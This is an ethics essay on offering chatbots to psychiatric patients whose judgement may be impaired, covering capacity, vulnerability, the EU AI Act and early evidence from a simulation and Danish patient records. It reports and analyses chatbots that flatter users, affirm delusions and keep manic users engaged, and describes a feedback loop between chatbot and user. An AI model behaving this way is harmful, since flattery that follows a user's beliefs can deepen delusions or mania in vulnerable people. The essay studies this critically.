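# The ethics of offering conversational AI to psychiatric patients with impaired judgement

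## Psychiatric ethics, chatbots and three cases

Psychiatric ethics is the branch of medical ethics that deals with the care of people with mental illness. One of its oldest problems is that mental illness can weaken the judgement a patient needs to accept or refuse treatment. Psychiatrists have an established approach to this problem for drugs, hospital admission and talking therapy. They assess whether the patient can decide, seek real consent from those who can, and owe protection and reasonable care to those who cannot. Chatbots, conversational AI systems built on large language models, raise the problem in a different form. Unlike a tablet, which works mostly through its chemistry, a chatbot works only through sentences, and their effect depends on what the reader takes them to mean. Some psychiatric illnesses alter that interpretation.

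### Psychosis, delusion, mania and insight

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, typically through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. A man is psychotic if he hears voices discussing him in an empty flat and cannot tell that nobody is there. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, certain drugs and a serious lack of sleep can all cause it.

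A delusion is a fixed belief that a person holds despite strong contrary evidence and that their culture does not explain. *Psychosis*, a guide from Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists, gives the example of believing that people on television are sending you messages meant only for you. The proviso about culture excludes ordinary religious beliefs. Someone who speaks to God in prayer may hold a normal belief, though the College advises concern if the belief becomes more extreme or begins to damage relationships. Delusions can also build on facts. If a person once worked with classified information and now believes that the government is watching them, friends may take longer to see that anything is wrong.

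Chatbots make this last difficulty worse because they address each user individually and fit each reply to what that user has written. A delusion about a chatbot can therefore grow out of something true, whereas the belief that a television is addressing a particular viewer is false from the start.

Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy, often with little sleep, inflated self-belief and poor judgement. A person who sleeps two hours a night and spends her savings on a new business idea may well be manic. Mania is the "high" of bipolar disorder, which about 1 in 50 adults will have at some point, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Bipolar disorder*. An untreated episode generally lasts three to six months. People in their first episode may not realise that anything is wrong, and may be annoyed when someone points it out. In a very severe episode, they may believe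 that they have special powers or an important mission, and the mania is then also psychotic.

Insight is a patient's awareness of being ill and of which experiences come from the illness. A woman who hears a familiar voice and tells her nurse that the illness is back has insight. Psychiatrists used to treat insight as something a patient either had or lacked. *The assessment of insight across cultures* reports that, by that standard, 97% of the patients examined in the International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia lacked it. Most researchers now divide insight into parts. *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis* (Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues, 2025) describes three: awareness of illness, attribution of symptoms to the illness, and a perceived need for treatment. A patient can accept the diagnosis and take the tablets while still believing that the voice is real. The review covers fifteen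 scales for measuring insight and reports that patients' self-ratings often differed from their clinicians' ratings, and that researchers had rarely tested whether the scales detect clinical change.

That gap matters because insight changes. *Role of Clinical Insight at First Month in Predicting Relapse* reports that insight seems to be worst in a first episode of psychosis and to improve in most patients over the following months, sometimes declining again later. Impairment is often partial and temporary, and some people have only one episode of psychosis. Even severely ill patients may have decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, an interview study with Swedish psychiatrists, cites evidence that incapacity may be about as common among general hospital inpatients as among psychiatric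 ones. A diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that someone cannot decide. Looking well is not conclusive either. The Royal College of Psychiatrists points out that many people with bipolar disorder still have problems with thinking between episodes, even when they seem better to others.

### The four principles, and what psychiatry adds

Most discussion of medical ethics uses four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised in 1979. *Principles of Bioethics*, by the ethicist Thomas McCormick, explains them with cases. Respect for autonomy requires clinicians to honour choices that a patient makes intentionally, with understanding and free of controlling influences. Beneficence requires them to benefit the patient, including by preventing harm. Non-maleficence forbids them to injure the patient by act or omission, and covers careless risks as well as deliberate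 injuries. Justice requires a fair distribution of care.

None of the four principles automatically outranks the others. Autonomy prevails when an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, understanding that she may die without it. When an ambulance brings in an unconscious accident victim, beneficence prevails because doctors presume that a reasonable person would want treatment. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. McCormick's clearest case of justified paternalism is protecting a suicidal patient whose condition has compromised their judgement. If the patient's judgement is actually sound, the same intervention overrides a competent choice and is much harder to defend.

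The philosopher Bernard Gert and colleagues object that the principles only list what to consider, with no agreed method for settling conflicts between them. The objection has some force for chatbots. A chatbot that answers at night may be the only help available to someone in a remote area, which counts in its favour under beneficence and justice, but it could also keep a manic person awake. The principles identify these considerations, but the decision has to depend on facts about the particular patient.

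Writers on chatbots have also given the principles uneven attention. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on conversational AI as a therapist. Privacy came up in 62 of them, safety in 52, and autonomy, the principle on which consent rests, in 12.

Psychiatry differs from other medicine first because the illness can affect the patient's ability to consent. A patient may, for example, have delusions about the doctor. The difference is one of degree, since, as *Law and psychiatry* notes, other specialties also treat people who temporarily or permanently lack capacity. Galderisi, Appelbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical challenges in contemporary psychiatry*, add that psychiatrists hold more power over their patients than most doctors do, and that society often expects them to predict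 and prevent dangerous behaviour. In some places that power has led to abuse. The World Psychiatric Association adopted its first ethical declaration in 1977, after reports that governments were using psychiatry for political ends.

The law also treats psychiatric and physical illness differently. In countries with well-developed law on consent, an adult who has capacity can refuse treatment for a physical illness even if the consequences are grave. Conventional mental health law permits compulsion where a person has a mental disorder and poses a risk to self or others, with no special regard to whether the person can decide. Galderisi and colleagues regard this as discrimination. They propose a single law for all patients, under which doctors could treat an objecting person only if the person's decision-making ability is impaired, whatever the cause, and the treatment is in their best interests.

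Gather and Scholten (2024), in *Aligning the “single law” proposal to the CRPD standard*, support the core of the proposal but worry that clinicians will take "best interests" to mean whatever is medically indicated. They would ask what the patient would have chosen with capacity, and would allow compulsion only where it is also suitable, necessary and proportionate. Critics with the opposite concern, cited in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, argue that some patients with self-destructive wishes would pass standard capacity tests while in real danger. The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than Gather and Scholten and reads the convention as always prohibiting involuntary psychiatric treatment, a position other commentators call unrealistic.

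Misjudging a patient's capacity is serious in either direction. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, a scoping review, reports the view that depriving capable people of their decisions is a form of abuse, while failing to notice incapacity may leave a person vulnerable. The debate about compulsion, however, concerns treatment that a patient refuses. With chatbots, the problem will often be that a patient wants to keep using something that may be harming them, and rules about forced treatment do not settle when anyone may take it away.

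### How a chatbot produces its replies

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. To write a reply, the chatbot selects one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The starting text normally includes the company's instructions and the conversation so far, up to a length limit, so each reply is based partly on what the user has asserted. If a conversation has been about a secret mission for three weeks, the next reply is likely to be about the mission too.

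The chatbot also has very little other evidence. A psychiatrist can notice that a patient is speaking fast, has lost weight or is wearing yesterday's clothes, and can call a relative. A typed conversation contains none of this information unless the user mentions it. Some products store notes from earlier conversations or accept speech and images, which helps somewhat.

Companies first train the model to predict how text continues, using an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it a good assistant. They then train it on human approval. In a common version, people read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A separate model learns from these choices to score any reply, and the company adjusts the chatbot until its replies score higher.

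Much of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the cost of accuracy, comes from this training on human ratings, because people tend to like agreement. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55 times out of 100, the scoring model will learn to give flattery a slightly higher score. Training then pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores higher, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. Companies train against sycophancy, and its strength varies between chatbots.

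Approval is an especially poor measure of benefit in psychiatry. Raters judge a reply immediately and never learn how it affected, for example, a reader who had not slept for four days. Good care sometimes means telling patients what they do not want to hear, and a manic patient may give an encouraging reply the highest rating.

### Three ways a chatbot reaches a patient

Conversational programs for therapy are older than today's large language models. In *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now*, Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx (2019) discussed programs such as Tess and Woebot, which responded to users without guidance from a human expert. They asked whether freely available programs should face the same risk assessment as other medical devices. A patient's protection depends heavily on who supplies the chatbot.

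When a patient gets the chatbot **through a clinic**, a clinician offers it as part of treatment, knows the patient's history and can be held accountable for the offer. Pillay (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians*, proposes that clinicians disclose any AI they use in treatment, including its limitations and its cost to the client, and let clients opt out, with a human alternative where feasible. Pillay drew these non-binding guidelines from the codes of four American professional bodies and from published AI principles.

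**In a trial**, researchers test the chatbot on volunteers under a written plan, which an ethics committee has normally reviewed. Participants may get closer attention than ordinary patients during the study. They should know, as NIMH tells prospective volunteers, that the main purpose of a trial is to gain knowledge that will help others in the future.

When a chatbot is offered as a consumer product, the user downloads an app or opens a website, and no clinician is involved. Some of these products offer emotional support. Deveci and Ekmekci (2026), in *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications*, examined four of them (Wysa, Youper, Amaha and Yuna). They stress that none should be mistaken for a clinically validated treatment. Only Yuna gave explicit information about risks and limitations, and that information was incomplete. The terms of service generally put much of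 the responsibility on the user. Other consumer chatbots are general-purpose assistants that people also use when distressed or ill.

Consumer chatbots may well reach people who have never used a mental health service. Pillay cites 2023 surveys by the Oliver Wyman Forum, a consultancy's research arm, in which 77% of respondents who had never sought mental health care said they were willing to try therapy from generative AI. These people might not all use it, but the figure suggests a large group with no clinician to warn them or notice a change in their condition. Ethicists have nonetheless concentrated on chatbots used in treatment. Of the 101 articles that Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues reviewed, 46 dealt only with chatbots used within treatment, 10 dealt only with independent use, and 44 covered both.

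### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented. None describes a real person.

**Case A.** A woman with bipolar disorder has had three manic episodes but has been well for a year and a half. She takes lithium to steady her mood. Her clinic offers her a chatbot for recording her mood and sleep between appointments. She asks who can read the conversations, thinks about the offer over a weekend and agrees.

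Her judgement that day gives no cause for concern. However, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists, a person who has had three or four manic episodes and takes lithium has about a 12% chance of another within the next year. The clinic is therefore offering the chatbot to someone who is well now but could become manic while she has it.

**Case B.** Five months later the same woman becomes manic. She sleeps very little, feels better than she has in years and talks to the chatbot from midnight until morning about a company she plans to start. Her sister is worried, which she finds insulting. She does not tell the chatbot how little she is sleeping, and its replies are warm and full of suggestions.

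The College advises relatives to steer a person who is becoming manic away from parties and heated discussions, because the excitement tends to push their mood higher. This advice seems to apply to an enthusiastic chatbot that is available all night, though it was not written about chatbots. The lost sleep is also a danger in itself, since extreme sleep deprivation can bring on psychosis. The woman consented to the chatbot, but in a different state of mind and for a different use. It is unclear whether that consent still counts, or whether the clinic would even know that anything had changed.

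**Case C.** A man with no psychiatric diagnosis uses a general-purpose chatbot at work and discusses religion and physics with it in the evenings. The chatbot praises his questions. Over several weeks he comes to believe that it has chosen him for a mission and is telling him so through its compliments. He stops seeing friends who doubt this.

He has no clinician, and he was asked to consent only to the terms of service. The company has no medical record to consult. He may be ill despite having no diagnosis, because a person can go through psychosis without ever receiving one. He may also hold a strange belief without being ill, so a psychiatrist would want to know how firmly he holds it against contrary evidence, whether anything in his background explains it, and whether he has been sleeping or taking drugs. According to NIMH, people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year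 before they receive treatment, so he could keep using the chatbot for that long before he sees a psychiatrist.

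## Vulnerability, and replies that mislead only some readers

In medical ethics, a person is vulnerable if their condition, situation or relationships raise their risk of being harmed or wronged. Clinicians and researchers owe vulnerable people extra protection, so it matters how they recognise them. Recognising vulnerability is hard in case C, where a company that protected only users with a known psychiatric illness would treat the man like everyone else.

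### Lists of vulnerable groups

The oldest way to identify vulnerable people is to list groups. The Belmont Report, a US national commission's 1979 statement of principles for research on human beings, gave as examples racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, find three reasons in the report for protecting such groups: their members may lack the capacity to consent, be easier to coerce or exploit, or run a greater risk of harm. Research codes still use lists. Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, point out that international guidelines for health research identify psychiatric inpatients as needing special protection.

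A list is quick to apply and easy to check, which matters to a busy ethics committee. A chatbot company could copy the method by asking new users about past diagnoses. The man in case C would truthfully answer that he has none. The woman in case A, who is well, takes her lithium and has a clinic looking after her, would have to declare bipolar disorder. The company would then protect her but not him, although he is probably in more danger.

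Rogers and colleagues report that critics find lists of vulnerable groups both too narrow and too broad. They are too narrow because committees that rely on them tend to treat vulnerability as an inability to consent. These committees then improve the consent procedure or exclude the group, and neither step protects anyone from a dangerous study design or a researcher with a conflict of interest. The lists are too broad because writers kept adding groups until nearly everyone counted as vulnerable, so the label does little to help a committee identify what a particular person needs. The narrowness matters more in case C, because the chatbot would still have praised the man every evening even if he had read and understood perfect terms of service.

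### Layers of vulnerability

The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that researchers think of vulnerability as layers. A person may have several layers, and can gain or lose them one at a time as circumstances change. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells Luna's example of a woman who is vulnerable because her country limits her reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. She is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate.

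Palk and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for ethics committees. The committee identifies as many layers as it can and ranks them by how much harm each could do and how likely that harm is. It then looks for triggers, the conditions that turn a risk into actual harm. For example, a psychiatric disorder may expose someone to harm where people despise mental illness but make little difference where they accept it. Finally, the committee looks for cascades, in which one layer creates or worsens others, and gives them priority because their harms compound. For example, a student with an undiagnosed disorder cannot concentrate, fails her courses and leaves university, after which her symptoms get worse and she loses touch with people.

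Several of the layers in case C are visible without a diagnosis. The man talks to the chatbot alone, in the evenings, about subjects where claims are hard to disprove. No clinician knows him. He may also have a tendency towards psychosis that nobody has noticed. The trigger is probably the chatbot's praise, which is tailored to whatever he has just written. A cascade begins when he stops seeing the friends who doubt him, because they were the people most likely to change his mind and he has more time for the chatbot without them.

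The company could act on some of these layers without knowing anything about his health, for instance by making the chatbot less flattering or by interrupting very long conversations, which is an advantage over a list. But someone has to look for the layers, and while an ethics committee can spend an afternoon on one study, a company has far too many users to examine each one this way. Whether software could do it is a separate question about monitoring. Luna's account also doesn't specify who has to act.

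### Sources of vulnerability, and who is responsible

Rogers and colleagues classify vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, having needs and depending on other people, and it varies with age, health and resilience. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. After losing its home in a flood, an insured family in a rich country may be vulnerable for a few weeks, while an uninsured family in a poorer country may be vulnerable more or less permanently. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, or from attempts to help that make things worse. For example, a person with a cognitive disability needs carers, who may abuse their role.

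The man's need for recognition is an inherent source of vulnerability, and his evenings alone with a chatbot that praises him are a situational one. It is less clear whether his vulnerability is also pathogenic, since nobody gave him the chatbot to help him. Case B fits that description better, since the clinic offered the chatbot to help the woman and it may now be making her illness worse. The clinic could make the same kind of mistake again by overreacting, for example by pressing her family to take away her phone, which she uses to keep in touch with friends. Rogers and colleagues want any response to support a person's agency as far as possible, because vulnerable people often already feel they have lost control.

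Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) deals more directly with who is responsible. Goodin argues that people are always vulnerable to someone in particular, with respect to a particular interest. The more one person's choices can affect another's interests, the greater the first person's duty to protect them. This duty does not depend on having agreed to it. Parents, for example, owe their children protection because the children depend on them.

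In case C, this makes it hard for the company to rely on its terms of service. The company never agreed to look after the man, but it decides how warmly the chatbot replies, and he doesn't. It doesn't know that he is becoming ill, so it can hardly owe him an individual response. But it could owe him a design that takes account of people like him, since a product with very many users will probably have some.

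Rogers and colleagues agree with Goodin that duties can arise without a contract, but they raise several difficulties. Goodin bases our duty to people who depend on us on whether we can help them, regardless of how they came to depend on us. The philosopher Eva Kittay objects that the history often does matter, and case C supports her. If the chatbot's flattery helped to make the man dependent, the company seems to owe him more than a bystander with the same power to help would. Another difficulty is that almost everyone is vulnerable to almost everyone else. Goodin replies that the principle applies first to people in dire need. Rogers and colleagues worry most that a duty to protect, with no matching duty to respect autonomy, invites paternalism. For example, a company that cared only about protection might program its chatbot to end the conversation whenever a user mentioned God.

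Of these tools, Luna's layers are the best for identifying the man as vulnerable, and Goodin's principle is the best for deciding who should protect him. Neither explains why a reply that thousands of other users would read without concern is dangerous to him.

### The problem of atypicality

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, offer an explanation. Their argument has five steps.

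1. A language model's typical replies are the continuations that it calculates to be most probable. Given a sentence about the last king of France before the First Republic, "Louis", it might give about 99% of the probability to "XVI".
2. Those replies generally suit typical users, who take the words to mean what most other people would take them to mean.
3. Some psychiatric patients interpret words differently from most people, and do so systematically. Delusions, acute intoxication and an unusual sensitivity to stimuli can all have this effect.
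4. A reply that suits most users can therefore be wrong for such a patient, and may harm them.
5. Better prompts and further training can make this less common but cannot rule it out.

Garcia and colleagues give the example of the phrase "Do everyone a favour, please". Most people would hear a mild request for help, but a patient prone to paranoia could hear a threat or an instruction to end their life.

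Something similar could happen in case C with a friendlier sentence. Suppose the man asks about time and eternity, and the chatbot replies that this is a wonderful question and that not many people notice the connection. Most users would take this as politeness. The man takes "not many people" to mean that someone has singled him out, and "notice" to mean that something is hidden. He then asks why it was him. The chatbot has no evidence that he is asking why he was *chosen*, so it would most likely reply with a friendly account of what makes his thinking unusual, such as his curiosity and openness to ideas. He reads this as a list of his qualifications for the mission. The chatbot has said nothing plainly false, and a healthy person checking the conversation might find nothing wrong with it.

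For the same reason, making chatbots more accurate would not be enough. Garcia and colleagues point out that questions and requests are neither true nor false, yet can still be badly wrong for the person who receives them. A chatbot that correctly identified a belief as delusional would still face the separate problem of how to respond to it.

In their other main example, a man with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. A chatbot would typically tell him to contact the police or find somewhere safe. This is good advice for someone whom a cartel really is pursuing, but it confirms the delusion of someone who is ill. Here the patient understands the reply as anyone else would, but the chatbot has misunderstood his message. Garcia and colleagues also mention a boy in Florida who died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot. His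 words to it could have described either a visit or his death, and its reply would have been appropriate if he had meant a visit.

Garcia and colleagues treat both kinds of mistake as the same problem, but I think it helps to separate them because they need different remedies. Plainer language and less praise would leave fewer replies that a patient could misread. Those changes would not help the man with the cartel, because the chatbot needs better information about him, or at least needs to ask for it before giving advice.

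### Why prompts and fine-tuning leave some risk

A prompt is the text given to a chatbot, and a carefully written one can change its behaviour considerably. Garcia and colleagues doubt that careful prompting will solve the problem, because nobody has a systematic theory of which prompts work and a patient in distress would struggle to experiment. This is a fair objection to relying on patients or busy doctors to write prompts, but it has less force against instructions that the company writes and adds to every conversation.

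Fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, is a more promising remedy. A company could use therapy transcripts from patients with a particular diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues expect this to work reasonably well for patients whose thinking follows a common, well-studied pattern, whom they call "typically atypical". But patients with the same diagnosis can differ greatly. One study they cite counted 227 combinations of symptoms that meet the criteria for major depression. Some patients also lack insight, and so have symptoms that no caregiver knows about. The man in case C may be one of them.

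Patients' circumstances also vary. Garcia and colleagues imagine a patient with severe anxiety and occasional paranoid thoughts, which come on when something disrupts her routine. Heavy snow has closed the only nearby shop, she is afraid of running out of medication, and the storm has stranded the partner who usually calms her down. A chatbot trained on many anxious patients might advise her to wait out the storm or call her partner. Both suggestions are sensible in general, but either could remind her how alone she is.

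The chatbot could do better by asking what is wrong and whether she has enough medication. Garcia and colleagues accept that such questions would help a good deal, but they have doubts about acute crises, when a patient may be unable to describe her state of mind or may not realise that a missed meal or a family argument matters. A company could try to get the missing information by continuously tracking her location, phone use and physical state. She might well refuse, and a patient with paranoid symptoms could get worse from knowing that a company was watching her.

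These arguments show that some risk will remain, as it does with every drug and every therapist. The decision depends on how large that risk is, which an argument about how language models work cannot settle. Only testing can show whether a well-trained chatbot would recognise the message about the cartel as a possible sign of paranoia nearly every time or would often miss it. Garcia and colleagues propose certifying chatbots for psychiatry in stages, one group of patients at a time, rather than rejecting them. They point out that the woman in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either.

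Garcia and colleagues respond to the objection that it is excessive to slow down a service that could help many people because a few would misread it. Their better reply is that precautions should reflect how severe a harm is as well as how common it is. They also point out that about 23% of Americans had some form of mental illness in 2022, but this is weak support because, as they partly concede, the figure includes a great many people with mild anxiety or depression who interpret words in the usual way. A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. Among 100 million users, even the lowest of NIMH's rates for new cases of psychosis would mean 15,000 people a year, whether or not the chatbot played any part.

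### Drugs, therapists and chatbots

A drug works largely regardless of what the patient believes about it. If the woman in case A came to think her lithium tablets were poison, she might stop taking them, which would matter a great deal. But as long as she took them, the lithium would reach her blood in much the same way. Expectations do influence how people feel on a drug, which is why researchers compare drugs with placebos, but expectations are only part of the effect.

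A chatbot affects patients almost entirely through how they interpret its replies, so two patients who receive the same sentence may, in practice, have received different treatments. If healthy reviewers test a chatbot for psychiatric use and judge its replies harmless, they have shown only that the replies are harmless to healthy readers. To learn whether the replies are harmless to patients, researchers would have to ask patients what they took the replies to mean.

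One could object that all of this applies to psychotherapy, since patients misinterpret therapists too. A paranoid patient might hear a threat in "I'll see you on Thursday." If dependence on interpretation were enough to make a treatment unsuitable, psychiatrists would have to stop talking to patients.

The usual answer is that a therapist can notice and correct a misreading. If the patient goes quiet or looks frightened, the therapist can ask what they thought the remark meant. Garcia and colleagues quote the psychiatrists Foley and Gentile, who observe that a patient's behaviour can direct a psychiatrist to a topic even when the patient insists it is unimportant. A typed message contains much less of this behavioural evidence.

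I find this answer mostly convincing, though it describes a difference of degree. Therapists miss things, and a misunderstanding at the end of a session may grow for a week before anyone corrects it, whereas a chatbot could ask a user straight away what they had understood. The more serious difference is that an unnoticed mistake can shape a chatbot's later replies. If the man in case C thanked a therapist for choosing him, the therapist would stop and find out what he meant. A chatbot that accepted his thanks would add the misunderstanding to the conversation on which its next reply depends. A self-help book can neither correct a misreading nor build on one. So the comparison with therapy supports using a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot, or a person supervising it, reliably catches these mistakes.

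### Exploitation and the European ban

A person can be vulnerable without anyone exploiting them. Goodin defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and the opportunity for it is greatest when one party controls something that the other needs and cannot get elsewhere. A compliment that a patient happens to misread may do harm, but nobody has taken advantage of the patient. A company would be taking advantage of manic users if it discovered that they stayed online longest and adjusted its chatbot to keep them there.

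Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some exploitation of this kind. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a system breaks it only if it meets every condition, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

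The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The guidelines define disability as a long-term impairment, which may be mental, that together with other barriers hinders a person's full participation in society. Bipolar disorder would often qualify, so the ban could protect the woman in case B. The man in case C probably falls outside it, because he has been unwell for only weeks, if at all. Loneliness does not count either, because anyone can experience it. The ban therefore has much the same weakness as the Belmont Report's list.

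Article 5(1)(a) covers everyone, so it may still protect people outside the listed groups. It adds a requirement, though, that the system use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission accepts that a system can learn to manipulate people through training on human feedback, even if nobody intends it. But the system is not in breach if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate precautions.

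A company can exploit a vulnerability without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, but its system must have that effect and must use the vulnerability in a harmful way. An app that disabled people merely find hard to use does not exploit them. The Commission also says that an AI system with an unintended bias against poor people does not automatically exploit them, but that its provider may be exploiting them if it knows of the unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and fails to correct it. By analogy, a chatbot that flatters all its users is probably not exploiting mania. A company that learned its chatbot was seriously harming manic users, and changed nothing, would have a much weaker defence.

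The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but it must be significant. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and recognises that psychological harm may build up slowly. One bad night would not be enough, but a long manic episode in which the woman lost her savings very likely would be. A plausible causal link would be hard to prove, because she had a substantial chance of becoming manic that year without any chatbot. Harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably foresee does not count.

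The Commission's examples help show when a chatbot designed to maximise engagement might fall under the ban. Its examples of psychological harm include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. By contrast, a companion app that is designed to seem human, and is more engaging as a result, is lawful if it is not otherwise manipulative in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The Commission's examples concerning disability include a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of patients' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

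Pursuing engagement is not in itself illegal. A regulator would need evidence that the design took advantage of a long-term condition and was likely to cause serious harm to people who have it. The Commission thinks the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so large. I expect most engagement-driven chatbots would escape Article 5(1)(b) unless the company's own records showed that it knew what was happening.

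### Objections to the label

Calling people vulnerable can harm them. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how the label hides the differences between people with mental illness and encourages others to see them all as unable to make decisions. Researchers then leave them out of studies to protect them, but this leaves them less protected because doctors know less about how to treat them.

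Palk and colleagues examine a case of this, the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research in poorer countries. Researchers sometimes leave inpatients out because ethics committees demand more justification for including them. Yet inpatients probably have the most severe forms of psychiatric disorders, and leaving them out may delay better treatments. Many people with schizophrenia score as well on tests of decision-making capacity as people without it, and teaching can improve the scores of others. Palk and colleagues also see a possible contradiction when a committee approves a capacity test for outpatients but does not let inpatients take it.

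The same thing could easily happen with chatbots. If researchers exclude everyone with a history of psychosis from their trials, those people will still be able to download the product, and nobody will know how it affects them.

Luna replies by giving up the "mere label" and keeping the layers, which describe circumstances that can change. This is an improvement, but layers can turn into labels too. If a company attached a note to the man's account saying that he talks about religion late at night, the note might stay there long after he had recovered. Others ask whether ethics needs the concept of vulnerability at all, since worries about it may just be worries about harm or consent. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* answers that the concept is still useful in practice if people would otherwise overlook those worries.

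Rogers and colleagues suggest that it helps to remember that everyone is vulnerable to some extent, because dependence is less humiliating when it is ordinary. For chatbots, this favours safeguards that apply to all users. A company that made its chatbot less flattering to everyone would not need to identify or embarrass vulnerable users. Some users would find the chatbot less pleasant, but that seems a minor drawback.

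Universal safeguards will not always be enough, though. A late night with a chatbot leaves most people tired the next day, but for the woman in case A it could be the start of a manic episode. Her clinic can plan for that only if someone has recorded that she has bipolar disorder.

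## What happens when people with psychosis or mania use chatbots

A clinic deciding what to tell the woman in case A would want to know how likely a chatbot is to make her ill, but nobody can yet quantify that risk. In 2025 journalists began to describe people who became deluded during intensive chatbot use, and researchers have since studied this using patients' records, individual cases, experiments on chatbots and company data. They have good evidence that many chatbots will go along with a delusion, but much weaker evidence about how often this harms anyone.

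### The proposed feedback loop

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest how the harm might come about. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In their account, the chatbot takes the place of the second person, although Dohnány and colleagues do not claim that it believes anything.

Suppose a man's colleagues go to lunch without him, and he asks a chatbot whether they are trying to exclude him. Training on human approval has made the chatbot agreeable, so it replies that his feelings make sense and that people often exclude a colleague this way. He takes this as the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider, although the chatbot has no information about his colleagues except what he has typed. Feeling surer, he remembers a meeting he wasn't invited to and mentions it. The chatbot bases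 its next reply on the whole conversation, which now contains two pieces of evidence for his suspicion and none against it. This makes it more likely to agree again, and each agreement makes him more certain. If he starts to avoid his colleagues, he also loses the easiest way to find out that they just forgot to include him.

Dohnány and colleagues think the loop could affect anyone slightly, but they expect a greater risk for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Psychiatrists call this "jumping to conclusions". People with psychiatric diagnoses are also lonelier on average, and lonely people tend to use chatbots more. A friend who heard the same suspicion every evening would probably argue at some point. A chatbot might too, but the user can then give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

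In mania, the loop might work through mood as well as belief. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced how users rated their own mood. An enthusiastic chatbot could therefore lift the mood of the woman in case B, though a small change in a mood rating is much milder than a manic episode.

They tested part of the loop with a simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee with the complaint about lunch, and another played the chatbot. The researchers varied how paranoid the employee was and gave the chatbot one of six personalities, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The regression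 coefficient was 0.45 for the employee's effect on the chatbot and 0.37 for the reverse.

This is fair evidence of how the chatbot contributes to the loop, at least for that model, but poor evidence of how a person would, because the employee was also a language model. A real person might have lost interest, phoned a friend or gone to bed. Dohnány and colleagues accept this limit and describe much of their proposal as speculative. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

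### Patients' records

Some of the best evidence about real patients comes from Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search through the notes on nearly 54,000 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one region. The notes ran from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read the notes independently and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients.

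Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Mania was the main problem for fewer than five, and the researchers withheld the exact number so that nobody could identify the patients. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

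The 38 cases among 54,000 patients don't establish that chatbots harm fewer than one psychiatric patient in a thousand, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. A note exists only if the subject came up and someone thought it worth recording. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He may well be right, but helpful uses probably went unrecorded too, since a patient who planned a week's meals with ChatGPT had little reason to tell a nurse. The rise in such notes over time doesn't show that harm is increasing either, because Østergaard thinks part of the rise is due to greater awareness among staff.

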